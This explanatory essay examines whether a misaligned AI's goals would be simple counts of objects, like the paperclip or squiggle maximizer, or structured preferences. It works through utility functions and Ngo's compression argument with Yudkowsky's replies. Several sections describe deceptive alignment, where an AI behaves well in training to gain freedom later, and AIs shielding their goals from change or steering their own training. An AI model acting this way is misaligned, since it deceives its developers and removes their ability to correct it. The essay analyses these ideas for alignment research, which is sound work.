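# Would misaligned AI goals be simple counts of objects or structured preferences?

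## The possible shapes of a goal

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The best-known example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that wants only to have as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth into paperclips to get them. An agent might instead want ten paperclips and nothing further, or it might have many preferences that affect one another, as people's preferences about work, company and rest do. Nobody knows which shape an unintended goal would have. The answer affects what a powerful misaligned system would do with the resources it controls, including how much people would have to offer it to cooperate.

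### How training can leave a goal nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing goals into it line by line. The system is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers a little at a time so that the network's behaviour scores higher on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for what the system did.

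Reward depends on behaviour, so two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation earn the same reward. Something else must then determine which goal the network learns. It might learn the one it can represent more easily, or keep the one it happened to pick up first. The difference appears only later, in a situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

Suppose developers want an AI that makes people happy. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, describes an AI whose final goal is the number of smiles in the world. Such a system could rearrange human faces or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones. Two faults could produce this goal. The first is outer misalignment, in which the reward itself is wrong. The developers might have rewarded smiles because they are easy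 to measure, and the AI learned to pursue what was rewarded. The second is inner misalignment, in which the trained system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The reward might have tracked happiness quite well, but smiles accompanied happiness so reliably that the network learned to pursue them for their own sake, as a proxy goal.

Inner misalignment is usually compared to human evolution, as in Wikipedia's *Inner alignment*. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, but the people it produced often pursue pleasure, sometimes at the expense of having children. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* ranks misaligned goals that develop during training as the most concerning catastrophic risk from advanced AI.

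### Paperclips and squiggles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used paperclips to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, could have "something completely arbitrary" as its only goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Such a machine might come about if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goal system. It would then convert first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories.

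In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that humans have a complicated evolved mixture of competing drives and may have no top goal at all, but that a superintelligence could have one clearly identified top goal. He recommended building it that way, since an agent with a definite and friendly top goal would have good reason to keep it. The single goal was therefore partly a design proposal. Present-day training does not let developers install a top goal this way, so anyone who still expects one clear goal needs another reason.

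Different versions of *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site closely tied to the alignment field, credit the example to different sources. Early versions credit Bostrom. A later one credits conversations between Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligent AI. The next version credits a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology.

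In February 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) argued with Keith Henson on another mailing list, SL4, about whether a machine could learn everything it needed to turn the world into paperclips while its goal stayed constant. Henson replied that a machine that started to think about what paperclips are for might switch from metal to plastic, start making report covers, and then reconsider whether papers should be fastened together at all. He was imagining a machine that values paperclips for what they do. Such a goal has a different shape from a count, because a paperclip is useful only if there is paper to hold.

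Most people know the story as one in which somebody tells an AI to make paperclips and it does so far too well. The Alignment Forum entry notes that many readers took it as a lesson about outer misalignment, and that Yudkowsky has since said he meant inner misalignment. In his account, the developers were aiming for some other goal, but the system's internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. An earlier wording in the LessWrong history stated this as fact, and the editors later attributed it to Yudkowsky, which seems rightly cautious. Whatever he had in mind, Bostrom's published version blames the designers, so readers had a textual basis for the outer misalignment reading.

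By April 2023, the editors had also replaced "paperclip" with "squiggle". A squiggle maximizer is a hypothetical AI that fills the universe with a tiny molecular pattern worthless to humans. Nobody would ask for molecular squiggles the way they might ask for paperclips, so the new name makes it harder to imagine that a careless factory owner caused the disaster.

The new name, "squiggle maximizer", changed the explanation of where the goal comes from, but the AI still wants as many identical things as possible. Such a goal is easy to explain if a person ordered paperclips, but harder to explain if it is an accident of training. Yudkowsky himself has guessed that there is only about a one in four chance that an uncontrolled superintelligence would spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles.

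### Five definitions

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that is unsure what an action will lead to can multiply the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and a maximizer picks the action with the highest expected utility.

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the utility of the agent in the original example as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. One paperclip that lasts 200 seconds is therefore worth the same as two that last 100 seconds each. The agent only has to prefer, among the actions it has evaluated, the one it expects to lead to the most paperclips, so it need not calculate perfectly.

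If every paperclip lasts equally long, the formula simplifies to U = n, where n is the number of paperclips. This goal is an additive count, meaning that its value is the sum of separate scores for separate objects, and each further copy adds the same amount. An additive count can include more than one kind of object, as in U = 2p + 3s, where p is the number of paperclips and s is the number of staples. If a staple takes as much metal as a paperclip, an agent with this goal makes only staples. So a goal that values many kinds of object can still lead an agent to make only one kind.

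A satiable goal is one that an agent can fully meet, after which more resources add nothing or almost nothing. The simplest utility function of this kind is U = min(n, 10), where n is the number of paperclips. Each of the first ten paperclips adds the same value, and any beyond that add nothing.

A goal with diminishing returns falls between these two. Each further unit is worth less to the agent than the one before. An example is U = ln(1 + n), where ln is the natural logarithm. The first paperclip adds about 0.69 to U and the hundredth about 0.01, so the agent always gains from making another paperclip, but the gain soon becomes small.

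Structured preferences are several values that interact, so the worth of one thing depends on context and on what else there is. For example, suppose utility is U = √(ab), where a and b are the amounts of Henson's paperclips and sheets of paper. Each good is then worth something only if there is some of the other. A hundred paperclips with no paper have a utility of zero, while twenty of each have a utility of 20. Human values have far more parts than this, and the parts interact in less regular ways.

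The word "satisficer" describes how an agent chooses, not what shape its goal has. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility is at least some fixed threshold T, instead of seeking the best one. An agent whose goal is an additive count can satisfice by taking the first plan it expects to produce a thousand paperclips. An agent with a satiable goal can also be a maximizer, searching thoroughly for the plan most likely to produce the ten paperclips it wants.

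### Four agents and one gamble

Four maximizers each choose between 40 units of matter for certain and a half chance of 100 units, with nothing otherwise. One unit of matter makes one object. The two-good agent can make paperclips or sheets of paper, and it splits its matter evenly because that gives the highest product of the two quantities. With 40 units, it makes 20 paperclips and 20 sheets of paper, for a utility of √(20 × 20) = 20.

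| Agent | Utility function | 40 units for certain | Half chance of 100 | Choice | Certain amount worth as much as the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive count | U = n | 40 | 50 | gamble | 50 units |
| Satiable | U = min(n, 10) | 10 | 5 | certain amount | 5 units |
| Logarithmic | U = ln(1 + n) | 3.71 | 2.31 | certain amount | about 9 units |
| Two goods | U = √(ab) | 20 | 25 | gamble | 50 units |

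Each row uses its own utility scale, so utilities can only be compared within a row. The last column is in units of matter and can be compared across agents. The satiable agent would give up the gamble for 5 units, while the count agent and the two-good agent would each require 50.

Those two agents have quite different goals, but they treat the gamble identically because the two-good agent's utility is linear in resources, even though its preferences interact. With R units of matter split evenly between the two goods, it gets √(R/2 × R/2), which is R/2, so twice the matter is worth exactly twice as much to it.

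### What a goal is made of, and how much it demands

An ordinary utility function scores outcomes, so it describes a goal's composition, meaning what the goal is made of. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory essay on attitudes to risk, uses a second kind of utility function, which gives the value of the best outcome an agent could reach with a given quantity of resources. This function describes the agent's appetite, meaning how much it gains from having more resources.

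What an agent values does not determine how much of it the agent wants. The agent that maximizes a count of paperclips and the satiable agent both care only about paperclips, but the first wants a galaxy's worth and the second wants a handful. Agents with structured goals vary just as much. If the two-good agent's utility is capped, so that U is the smaller of √(ab) and 10, it takes the certain 40 units. Without the cap, it has as much reason as any paperclip maximizer to acquire all the matter it can reach. Evidence about whether an AI cares about one simple thing or has rich, humanlike, interacting preferences would therefore not show whether it would be content with a modest share of the world.

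An agent's willingness to gamble also depends on its circumstances. Suppose that the two-good agent has 25 sheets of paper and can't make more, so all its matter goes into paperclips. Forty units for certain are worth √(40 × 25), about 31.6, and the gamble is worth half of √(100 × 25), which is 25. The agent now refuses the gamble, although its goal hasn't changed. A structured goal can therefore have diminishing returns when an ingredient is scarce. The essay gives a more general reason to expect diminishing returns in most agents: they take the best opportunity available at each stage, and the best ones tend to run out. That argument is weaker for an agent that only wants copies of one object, since each copy is as good an opportunity as the last, at least until materials become hard to get.

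An agent can also value each extra unit of resources more as it gains more of them. The essay describes an agent whose utility doubles with every extra unit. In the choice above, it would give up the certain 40 units for a roughly one-in-a-quintillion chance of 100. The essay leaves open whether misaligned AI would have accelerating or diminishing returns. Several readers replied that an agent with accelerating returns would soon gamble away everything it had, so a powerful one would be unlikely to last long.

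### Behaviour that tells the shapes apart

Nobody can yet confidently read a utility function off a trained network, so much of the evidence has to come from behaviour. It is useful to watch whether the agent stops, whether it trades quantity for variety, how it treats gambles, and whether its choices depend on context.

Checking whether an agent stops looks like the simplest test of whether its goal is satiable, but the result is easy to misread. A maximizer with a satiable goal may keep working after it has its ten paperclips in order to make sure of them. If there is a 1% chance that it will lose the whole batch, its expected utility is 9.9, and a second batch stored elsewhere, with its own 1% risk, raises that to 9.999. The gain is tiny, but a maximizer with nothing else to do would make the second batch. A goal that an agent can finish may also require a great deal beforehand. The Alignment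 Forum entry mentions an AI that converts all available mass into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. (People working with AI proved it in November 2026 without any such conversion.) An agent that does stop may have met its goal, be a satisficer, or have run out of things it knows how to do.

An agent that counts objects tends to make only one kind, while agents with most other goals make a mix. The agent that scores paperclips at 2 and staples at 3 never makes a paperclip if both take the same amount of matter. The two-good agent gives up paperclips for paper whenever it has too many paperclips and too little paper. But a mixed output does not prove that the value of one good depends on the amount of the other. An agent with U = ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b) scores the two goods separately and still splits its matter evenly, because each extra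 unit of a good adds less utility than the last.

Choices between gambles reveal things that choices between certain outcomes cannot. An agent with U = ½ ln a + ½ ln b ranks all certain mixtures containing some of both goods in the same order as an agent with U = √(ab), because its formula is the logarithm of the other. But it would refuse any gamble that might leave it without one of the goods, while the √(ab) agent accepted such a gamble in the example above. Gambles over resources are mainly evidence about appetite, and on those alone, the √(ab) agent looks the same as the additive count.

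An agent that counts paperclips and sheets of paper equally will swap one for one, whatever it already owns. The two-good agent's trades depend on context, in this case what it already has. With 80 paperclips and 5 sheets, it would give up 13 paperclips for one more sheet, but with 5 paperclips and 80 sheets, it would not give up even one. The context has to be something the goal is about. A system whose choices change with the wording of a question or the order of the options also depends on context in a loose sense, but that may mean only that it has no settled preference.

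## The argument that the simplest goals are counts of small objects

Since nobody can yet determine a trained network's goals by inspecting it, some researchers have tried to infer the goals that training is likely to produce from general facts about intelligence. In 2024 Richard Ngo, first author of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, set out such an argument for squiggle maximizers. He reasoned that more intelligent systems represent their knowledge in simpler forms, and that the simplest goals are to have as much as possible of some tiny thing across the whole reachable universe. If both claims are right, an AI's goals should move towards squiggle maximization as it becomes more intelligent.

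Ngo was trying to put Yudkowsky's view into terms that made sense to him. He did not claim that the argument was new, that he endorsed it, or that Yudkowsky would. Yudkowsky seems not to endorse it, because Ngo notes in *Distributed vs centralized agents*, slides posted in February 2026, that Yudkowsky disagrees with his emphasis on compression.

### Intelligence as compression

Ngo treats intelligence as the ability to find and use patterns in the world. A system that recognizes a cat in a grid of pixels can store the fact that there is a cat, plus any details that don't fit the pattern, instead of storing every pixel. File compression programs work in roughly the same way. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has long argued that intelligence is about compression, and created a prize for programs that compress text. Ngo thinks the success of systems that learn by predicting raw data, as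 language models do, has vindicated Hutter.

The argument does not depend on which part of training compresses an AI's representations, the internal forms in which it holds information. Ngo compares this to science, where a breakthrough may come in a debate, a dream or a flash of insight, but a successful theory always covers many observations with a few principles. He concludes that strong forces will push a superintelligence's representations to become highly compressed. An AI has to represent its goals somehow, so he assumes that the same forces will compress those too.

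### Goals that add up

An agent has an easier job if it can score the parts of an outcome separately and add up the scores, because it then needs no rules about how the parts affect one another. Ngo calls goals of this kind linearly decomposable. He lists four ways in which a goal can decompose, and allows that there may be more:

- Over time, the agent scores each moment and adds up the moments, as reinforcement learning systems commonly add up the reward from each step.
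- Over space, it scores each region by what that region contains.
- Over possible worlds, it scores each way things could turn out, weights the score by its probability, and adds up the results.
- Over features, it scores each property of an outcome separately, so that extra speed in a car is worth the same amount whether or not the car is safe.

Ngo derives squiggles from decomposability over space. He holds that, all else equal, goals that apply to smaller regions are more decomposable, so the most decomposable goals concern very small regions. A cubic nanometre can contain a particular arrangement of atoms, but nobody could check it for freedom or justice, even in principle.

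Decomposability over possible worlds gives no reason to expect a count, because the goals of every expected utility maximizer decompose this way, including those of the satiable agent and the agent with two interacting goods. Ngo suggested that risk aversion could stop a goal from decomposing over possible worlds, but a commenter pointed out that it need not. The agent with U = ln(1 + n) refused a half chance of 100 units of matter, yet it valued that gamble at ½ × ln 101 + ½ × ln 1, which is a sum over possible worlds.

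Suppose, on the other hand, that an agent's goal decomposes over space, so the agent divides the universe into equal regions and adds up their scores. If every region takes the same resources to bring from worthless to perfect, twice the resources produce twice as many perfect regions and twice the utility, so the goal is linear in resources. The satiable goal U = min(n, 10) does not decompose over space, because a paperclip in one region adds value only if there are fewer than ten elsewhere.

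The regions could be any size, though. An agent might score each city by how well its buildings suit one another and then add up the scores. It would have structured preferences within each city and still want as many cities as it could get. The agent therefore wants more without limit because it adds up regions, whatever their size. To conclude that it would want tiny objects, Ngo also needs the claim that goals about smaller regions are simpler.

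### Rooms and lightcones

The simplest goals in Ngo's argument are also broadly scoped, meaning they apply across large regions of space and long stretches of time. His example of a narrow goal is to maximize the number of squiggles in this room. An agent with that goal gets strongly diminishing returns from more resources, since it can do little with them once the room is full.

Ngo argues that a room may be harder to specify than a universe, even though it is smaller, because the concept of a room depends on many human norms and has many edge cases. For example, it is unclear whether a room includes its doorway or the space inside its walls, and whether it is still the same room after someone knocks through to the one next door. An agent that pushes hard on its goal will run into such cases and need an answer for each. "Our lightcone" is the region that light, or anything slower, could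 reach from here. It has far fewer edge cases because physics fixes its boundary.

An earlier version of the argument dropped the boundary, so the goal was to have as many squiggles as possible. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, objected that utility functions without an upper limit violate constraints on rational choice. Ngo took this as a sign that such functions have hidden complexity. Alex Zhu added that even "in our lightcone" gets complicated if there are many universes. Ngo describes this part of the argument as vague and speculative, and claims only that it makes his conclusion plausible.

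The comparison with a room is an argument against limits that rely on human concepts, but a goal can have other kinds of limit. A cap of a million squiggles adds only a short number to the description. Ngo himself gives "on this planet" as an example of a scientifically grounded boundary, and an AI with that goal would have little use for other galaxies except as a means to its ends on Earth. That limit would not protect people on Earth, but simplicity seems to be a stronger argument for goals about small, countable things than for goals of making as many of them as possible.

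### How good behaviour could free a goal to drift

Training works against any drift towards squiggles. An AI that starts making them instead of doing its job gets a low reward, and training changes it. But this only works while the AI's goal shows in its behaviour.

An AI that understands it is in training might behave well for strategic reasons, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Suppose it has a complicated long-term goal that its developers would not like. It reasons that if it writes good code and answers politely now, people will trust it more and give it more freedom later. If its goal were to make squiggles instead, the same reasoning would lead to the same behavior. Both goals would earn the same reward, so the reward would no longer keep the AI's goal from changing.

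Other pressures could then shape the AI's goals unopposed. Developers commonly use regularization, a family of techniques that favour simpler networks. Some researchers hope it would remove a hidden goal, but Ngo worries that it would simplify the goal instead. Even an AI that started out aligned could become steadily more misaligned during training with no change in its behaviour. He also expects goals to become simpler through value systematization, in which an agent replaces many particular values with one simpler principle.

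This mechanism favours long-term goals, since an AI that wants squiggles in this room this afternoon gains nothing by waiting. But it doesn't favour counts over other long-term goals. An AI that wanted a future full of varied art would have just as good a reason to behave well in the meantime, so the argument for counts still depends on the pressure towards simplicity.

That pressure might also remove the goal, since a network without the machinery for a distant goal is simpler than one with it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay on which motives training tends to strengthen, considers an AI that never has to do anything in training except earn reward. Its tendency to pursue something else would go unused and might disappear, leaving an AI that wants only reward. The essay adds that reasoning from a distant goal to good behaviour today takes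 time, so training may favour motives that don't require that reasoning.

The essay also gives reasons for Ngo's view. One general motive can produce rewarded behaviour in every situation, and it may need fewer parameters than a patchwork of separate motives. A patchwork, which the essay calls a kludge, also does badly in new situations for which it has no tailored motive. But if developers use only a handful of reward functions, one motive for each might be enough.

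*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, acknowledges that the model leaves out what happens when AIs reflect on their motives, and that this reflection might be the main cause of what they want. Ngo expects some of the simplification to come from an AI's own reasoning, so the selection model can't show whether he is right.

### Yudkowsky's separate route to small objects

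Yudkowsky replied to Ngo in the comments with a reason for expecting small objects that does not involve compression. He wrote that a very wide variety of utility functions are best satisfied by making lots of small things, "because each thing scores one point". An agent that gets a point per object will make each object as small as it can be and still count. People similarly buy a cookie for a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars, because overspending leaves them less for other things they enjoy.

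With R kilograms of matter and a minimum of m kilograms per object, the agent can make R/m objects, so halving m doubles its utility. The objects need not be simple. If the agent counts mechanical clocks, and a clock must have a hundred working parts to qualify, it will make the smallest hundred-part clocks it can. But Yudkowsky's reasoning assumes a goal that gives one point per object. It explains why an agent with that goal would make small objects, but not why an AI would have that goal.

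Perhaps only part of the goal has to be a count. One commenter suggested that a superintelligence would find the best way to satisfy any decomposable part of its motives, which could well mean making many copies of something microscopic. Ngo replied that his argument applies equally well to an AI with many goals, and that the question is why any of them would take this form.

A small additive term in a utility function can determine how an agent uses most of its resources. Suppose an agent's utility is U = ln(1 + a) + n/1000, where a is units of matter made into art and n is units made into squiggles. More art adds about 1/(1 + a) utility per unit, which exceeds the 1/1000 from squiggles until the agent has 999 units of art. With 500 units of matter, the agent would make only art, and an observer would see no sign that it cared about squiggles. With a million units, it would put 999 into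 art and the other 999,001 into squiggles. This result depends on the two terms being added together. If art and squiggles were each worthless without the other, the agent would keep making art.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky for rough odds that a misaligned superintelligence would primarily value small molecular squiggles. Yudkowsky answered "maybe 1:3 against", which is the source of the one-in-four guess. He said he had never considered the question before that day, and that the figure didn't sound wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. If that margin applies to the odds, one order of magnitude gives a range of about 3% to 77%, and two give about 0.3% to 97%, which makes the figure hard to treat as a forecast.

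He also wrote that it would not shock him if AIs ended up with goals far more complicated than human ones. The most obvious way this could happen is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, creates preferences much faster than evolution and human learning do, and the AI keeps a significant fraction of them when it reflects on its goals. He thought the second step was much less likely than the first. Detailed random noise could also enter the AI's first attempt at reflection and then become fixed.

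Yudkowsky says that his wider case does not depend on squiggles being small or simple. They could be giant mechanical clocks, or nickel squiggles the size of a solar system, as long as they would be worthless even to someone with a very generous view of what has value. Ngo agreed that the particular type of goal was not crucial, and said he used squiggles because they are so clearly not valuable. So Yudkowsky could be right that misaligned AI would be a disaster even if Ngo's reconstruction fails. The compression argument is still the one to test for predicting the shape of an AI's goals, because the reasoning about points assumes that the goal is a count.

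### Whether goals shrink along with knowledge

The longest dispute under Ngo's post was about whether a system that compresses its knowledge must also compress its goals. One commenter imagined a simple AI that chooses from the numbers 1 to 10 and wants to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. A smarter version realizes that it wants an even number. Its description of the goal is shorter, but it wants the same thing as before. On this view, better concepts let an AI state its goal more concisely but don't move the goal itself towards squiggles.

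The example works only if the numbers stop at 10. If 11 and 12 are added, the AI that remembers a list still accepts five numbers, while the AI that remembers a rule accepts six. A compressed goal can agree with the original on every past case but differ on new ones.

Ngo himself replied that beliefs and goals are hard to separate, because wanting something is often much like having a deep-rooted belief that it would be good. He gave the example of a person who wants to reach the edge of the Earth and then learns that the Earth is round. To keep the goal unchanged, they would have to imagine a flat world in which the known laws of physics are wrong and every photograph from space is fake, which is very complicated. They would more naturally adapt the goal, perhaps to going into space or reaching the poles.

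The commenter still expected the new goal to be nearly the same as the old one. That seems unlikely when the old goal rests on mistaken ideas, so Ngo has the stronger argument on this point. But his examples show only that goals change to fit new concepts, not that they end up anything like a count of squiggles. For example, the goal of going into space is no closer to a count of tiny objects than the earlier goal of reaching the edge of the Earth.

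Another commenter argued that a dog seems to have more complex goals than a paramecium, a single-celled organism, and that human goals are more complex still. A smarter animal may represent any given thing more compactly, but it can also represent things that a simpler one cannot. The mathematician Terence Tao, for example, wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. Greater intelligence makes new simple goals possible, but also new complicated ones, so it is not obvious why the balance would shift towards simple goals.

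Evolution shaped these species separately, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about how one mind changes as it becomes more capable. The evidence from individual minds is no stronger. Ngo said that his own brain often tries very hard to simplify his moral goals, while the commenter who wrote about even numbers reported that growing wiser had always made them appreciate more deeply how complex such goals were.

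Other readers doubted that an AI must compress even its knowledge further as it becomes more intelligent, since with plenty of storage it has no reason to simplify a representation if that makes it less useful. Ngo accepted much of this in his first follow-up. Chemistry follows from physics in principle, but people and language models still store chemical facts because working them out each time would be slow. He said this made his premise about compression much less plausible, and replaced it with the claim that intelligence makes representations more systematic. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory doesn't forget any facts about the park's animals, but gains a few principles that imply many of them. Ngo did not think anyone could yet justify the new premise rigorously.

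The revised premise is more believable, but it gives less reason to expect squiggles. The ranger ends up knowing more than before, and an AI could likewise add a simple principle to its many particular goals without losing any of them. Ngo answers that an agent with many conflicting goals and no easy way to settle the conflicts will struggle to act coherently. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also keep finding cases that its existing categories don't cover, and will need unifying principles to decide them.

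### Large features and digital outputs

Even if an AI's goals become simpler, they may not become goals about small things. One commenter gave the example of convolutional neural networks, which recognize images by passing them through layers. The early layers respond to small details such as edges, while later ones respond to things like dogs, which can take up much of the picture. The network's most compressed summary of an image therefore describes a large region of it, and the commenter expected an advanced AI to care about large structures for the same reason.

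Ngo replied that the representation of a dog should include everything needed to use the concept, such as the neurons for fur, mouths and barking. The commenter answered that "dog" would then be a complicated concept that takes a lot of intelligence to have, whereas intelligence was supposed to make representations simpler. The commenter also thought Ngo was using "compressed" in two senses. A network can summarize a picture in the single word "dog", but it needs a great many parameters to get from the pixels to the word.

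Another objection was that the post treats an AI as something that turns one state of the universe into another, whereas a neural network turns digital inputs into digital outputs. A goal about the arrangement of the universe is not at all simple to specify in terms of those inputs and outputs. *The behavioral selection model* makes the related point that arguments about simplicity have usually considered a goal in isolation rather than all the weights that produce the behaviour. An AI that pursues squiggles needs to know what molecules are, model the world beyond its inputs and work out why it should behave well in training. An AI that follows a rule such as closing every bracket it opens needs to do almost none of this. But a very capable AI would have a detailed model of the world anyway, and defining a goal in terms of something already in that model might add little complexity.

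### Goals that resist simplification

Ngo came to think that commenters had not pressed the best objection, which is that an AI might accept some loss of intelligence or capability to keep a complicated goal. An AI generally has reason to protect its current goals, because a future version with different goals would not pursue them. Ngo also thought it very plausible that human efforts could prevent the drift, but he noted that assuming this more or less means assuming that alignment will succeed. An AI would still have an interest in preserving its goals however intelligent it became.

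In *Coalitional agency*, his second follow-up, Ngo asks how this conservatism would trade off against the pressure to systematize. He imagines a medieval believer whose highest priority is getting to heaven, and who then comes to believe that souls and heaven don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive. Keeping it unchanged would mean acting on increasingly convoluted reasoning about what would be best if God existed after all. Ngo expects AIs to preserve some of their goals and simplify others.

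He pictures the outcome as a bargain in which each goal acts like a small agent with its own interests, and one further goal is to make the others more systematic. Squiggle maximization occurs only in the limiting case where the systematizing goal has an arbitrarily strong bargaining position. Otherwise, the AI's final goals depend heavily on the ones it started with, much as an adult's life still reflects some childhood ambitions.

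Ngo calls these ideas speculative and vague. They require parts of an AI to understand their own situation and to keep agreements that nobody enforces. The AI must also be able to influence its own training, perhaps by choosing the data or by persuading the people in charge.

The original argument also depends on whether the AI can influence its training. Behaving well keeps the reward high, but regularization acts on a network whatever its reward, so good behaviour alone would not stop an AI's goal from drifting. The AI would have to notice the drift and be able to prevent it. An AI that can deceive its developers throughout training may be close to having those abilities. The drift towards squiggles is therefore most plausible in an AI that can hide its goal but cannot yet prevent it from changing.

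## What counts as simple for a trained network

Ngo assumes that counts of small objects are among the simplest goals an AI could have. Computer scientists have an exact measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest description, but it depends on the language chosen for the descriptions. A network trained on human text may use a very different language from that of physics, so the same goal can have a short description in one and a long description in the other.

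### Description length and the simplicity prior

The description length of something is the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest description that picks it out in some fixed language. When the descriptions are computer programs, this number is called Kolmogorov complexity. Short descriptions are scarce, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) points out that at most 2ᵏ prediction rules can have a description length of k bits or less.

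Before seeing any data, a learner with a simplicity prior assigns a weight of 2⁻ᵏ to a hypothesis k bits long. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

The formula's penalty on length can be derived from coin tosses. Suppose a coin toss sets each bit of a computer's memory, and the computer runs whatever program results. A particular 100-bit program then has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, because 100 tosses must come out right and the rest of the memory can contain anything. A particular 90-bit program needs ten fewer tosses to come out right, so it is 1,024 times as likely.

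Translating a description from one programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translating program. Theorists usually ignore this constant because it matters less as descriptions get longer. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will behave well in training in order to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) is unsure whether the constant can be safely ignored when predicting which goal an AI will have. His doubt seems justified, because a goal might take a few dozen bits to state in one language, while the translator could be thousands of bits long. Musat (2026) notes in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that on finite data, someone could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity.

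There is no perfect language that would solve this. Sterkenburg (2026) explains why in *Solomonoff induction*, a chapter on the best-known attempt at a universal simplicity prior, using an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable method for predicting the next bit of a sequence, someone can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. That sequence follows a computable rule, yet the method never learns it. Every learner does well on some patterns and badly on others, so finding out what is simple for a neural network requires studying neural networks.

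### The price of pointing at a concept

The language of physics has words only for particles, positions and forces. To use invented numbers, describing a molecule of shape S in this language might take 200 bits, while describing what people would approve of might take a million, because that description has to build people and their opinions out of particles.

Now suppose a network has learned 2²⁰ concepts (about a million) from human text, each stored at a 20-bit address. One of them is the concept of what people would approve of. The network already needed this concept to predict text, so a goal can refer to it by its address, which adds only 20 bits. Nobody has written about shape S, so the network has no address for it and must assemble it from its concepts of atoms, bonds and angles, which takes 120 bits.

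| What the goal is about (invented figures) | Language of physics | Network trained on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules of shape S | 200 bits | 120 bits |
| What people would approve of | 1,000,000 bits | 20 bits |

A simplicity prior overwhelmingly favours the molecule when goals are described in the language of physics, but it favours human approval by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 when they are described in the network's language. This doesn't make the intended goal likely, because "paperclip", "what the person grading this answer will approve of" and "what sounds impressive" also have 20-bit addresses. Simplicity hardly distinguishes between these goals, so something else about training has to determine which one the network learns.

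Carlsmith credits the image of a pointer to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and doubts that an argument can rely on it heavily. He still uses it for a rough estimate. If an AI has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own address. At one parameter per bit, a pointer to a concept would take about 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion. He estimates that even storing a concept like honesty from scratch would take at most about a million parameters, and an AI that only pretends to be honest needs that concept anyway.

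Fifty parameters is a negligible share of a large network, but under a literal 2⁻ᵏ prior, a goal that is 50 bits shorter is about a quadrillion times as probable. The effect of such a small difference therefore depends heavily on how strictly training follows that prior.

Addresses might also differ in length. Carlsmith imagines a database with "pleasure" at location 15 and wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, at location 125,355. Nobody knows whether networks store concepts anything like this, or what would give one concept a shorter address than another. One candidate is how prominent a feature was in training, which may also affect whether an agent trained in mazes pursues an object's shape or its colour.

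Some evidence suggests that training attaches behaviour to concepts a network already has. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model to follow instructions in English, and the model then also followed instructions in French. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* cites this as a sign that the model had learned some representation of obedience that worked across languages. The paper predicts that the goals of more advanced systems will be formulated in terms of such high-level representations.

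### What researchers have measured

The idea that neural networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions owes much to Valle-Pérez and colleagues' 2018 paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions from inputs to output, and the network could express almost all of them.

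The researchers repeatedly drew this network's parameters at random, without training it, and recorded which function resulted. Some functions turned up far more often than others, whereas if all were equally likely, the same one would practically never turn up twice. All of the common functions were simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. The reason resembles the coin-tossing argument. Many different parameter settings compute the same function, and simple functions have many more settings than complicated ones. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) credits the same researchers with evidence that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises.

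Findings about random parameters might not apply to trained ones, so Mingard and colleagues (2020) compared gradient descent with random sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler*. They concluded that training comes close to picking at random from the parameter settings that fit the data. If so, training inherits the preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025) made the case in more detail in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, and also found unusual settings in which the preference breaks down.

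The preference for simple functions depends partly on design choices. *Can Transformers Really Do It All* (2026) reports earlier findings that it can change with the activation function, the formula each neuron applies to its input. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2025 project in which specially designed neurons made networks tend to learn complicated functions instead.

A function can be short to write as a program but hard for a network to learn. A parity function, for example, checks whether an odd number of certain inputs are on. A programmer can write it in one line, but gradient descent finds it very hard to learn when many inputs matter, because a network that uses all but one of them still predicts the output no better than chance. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also tend to learn functions whose output rarely changes when a single input changes,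 whereas parity changes whenever any one of the inputs it counts does. If some goals are like parity, a short description would not make them easy to learn.

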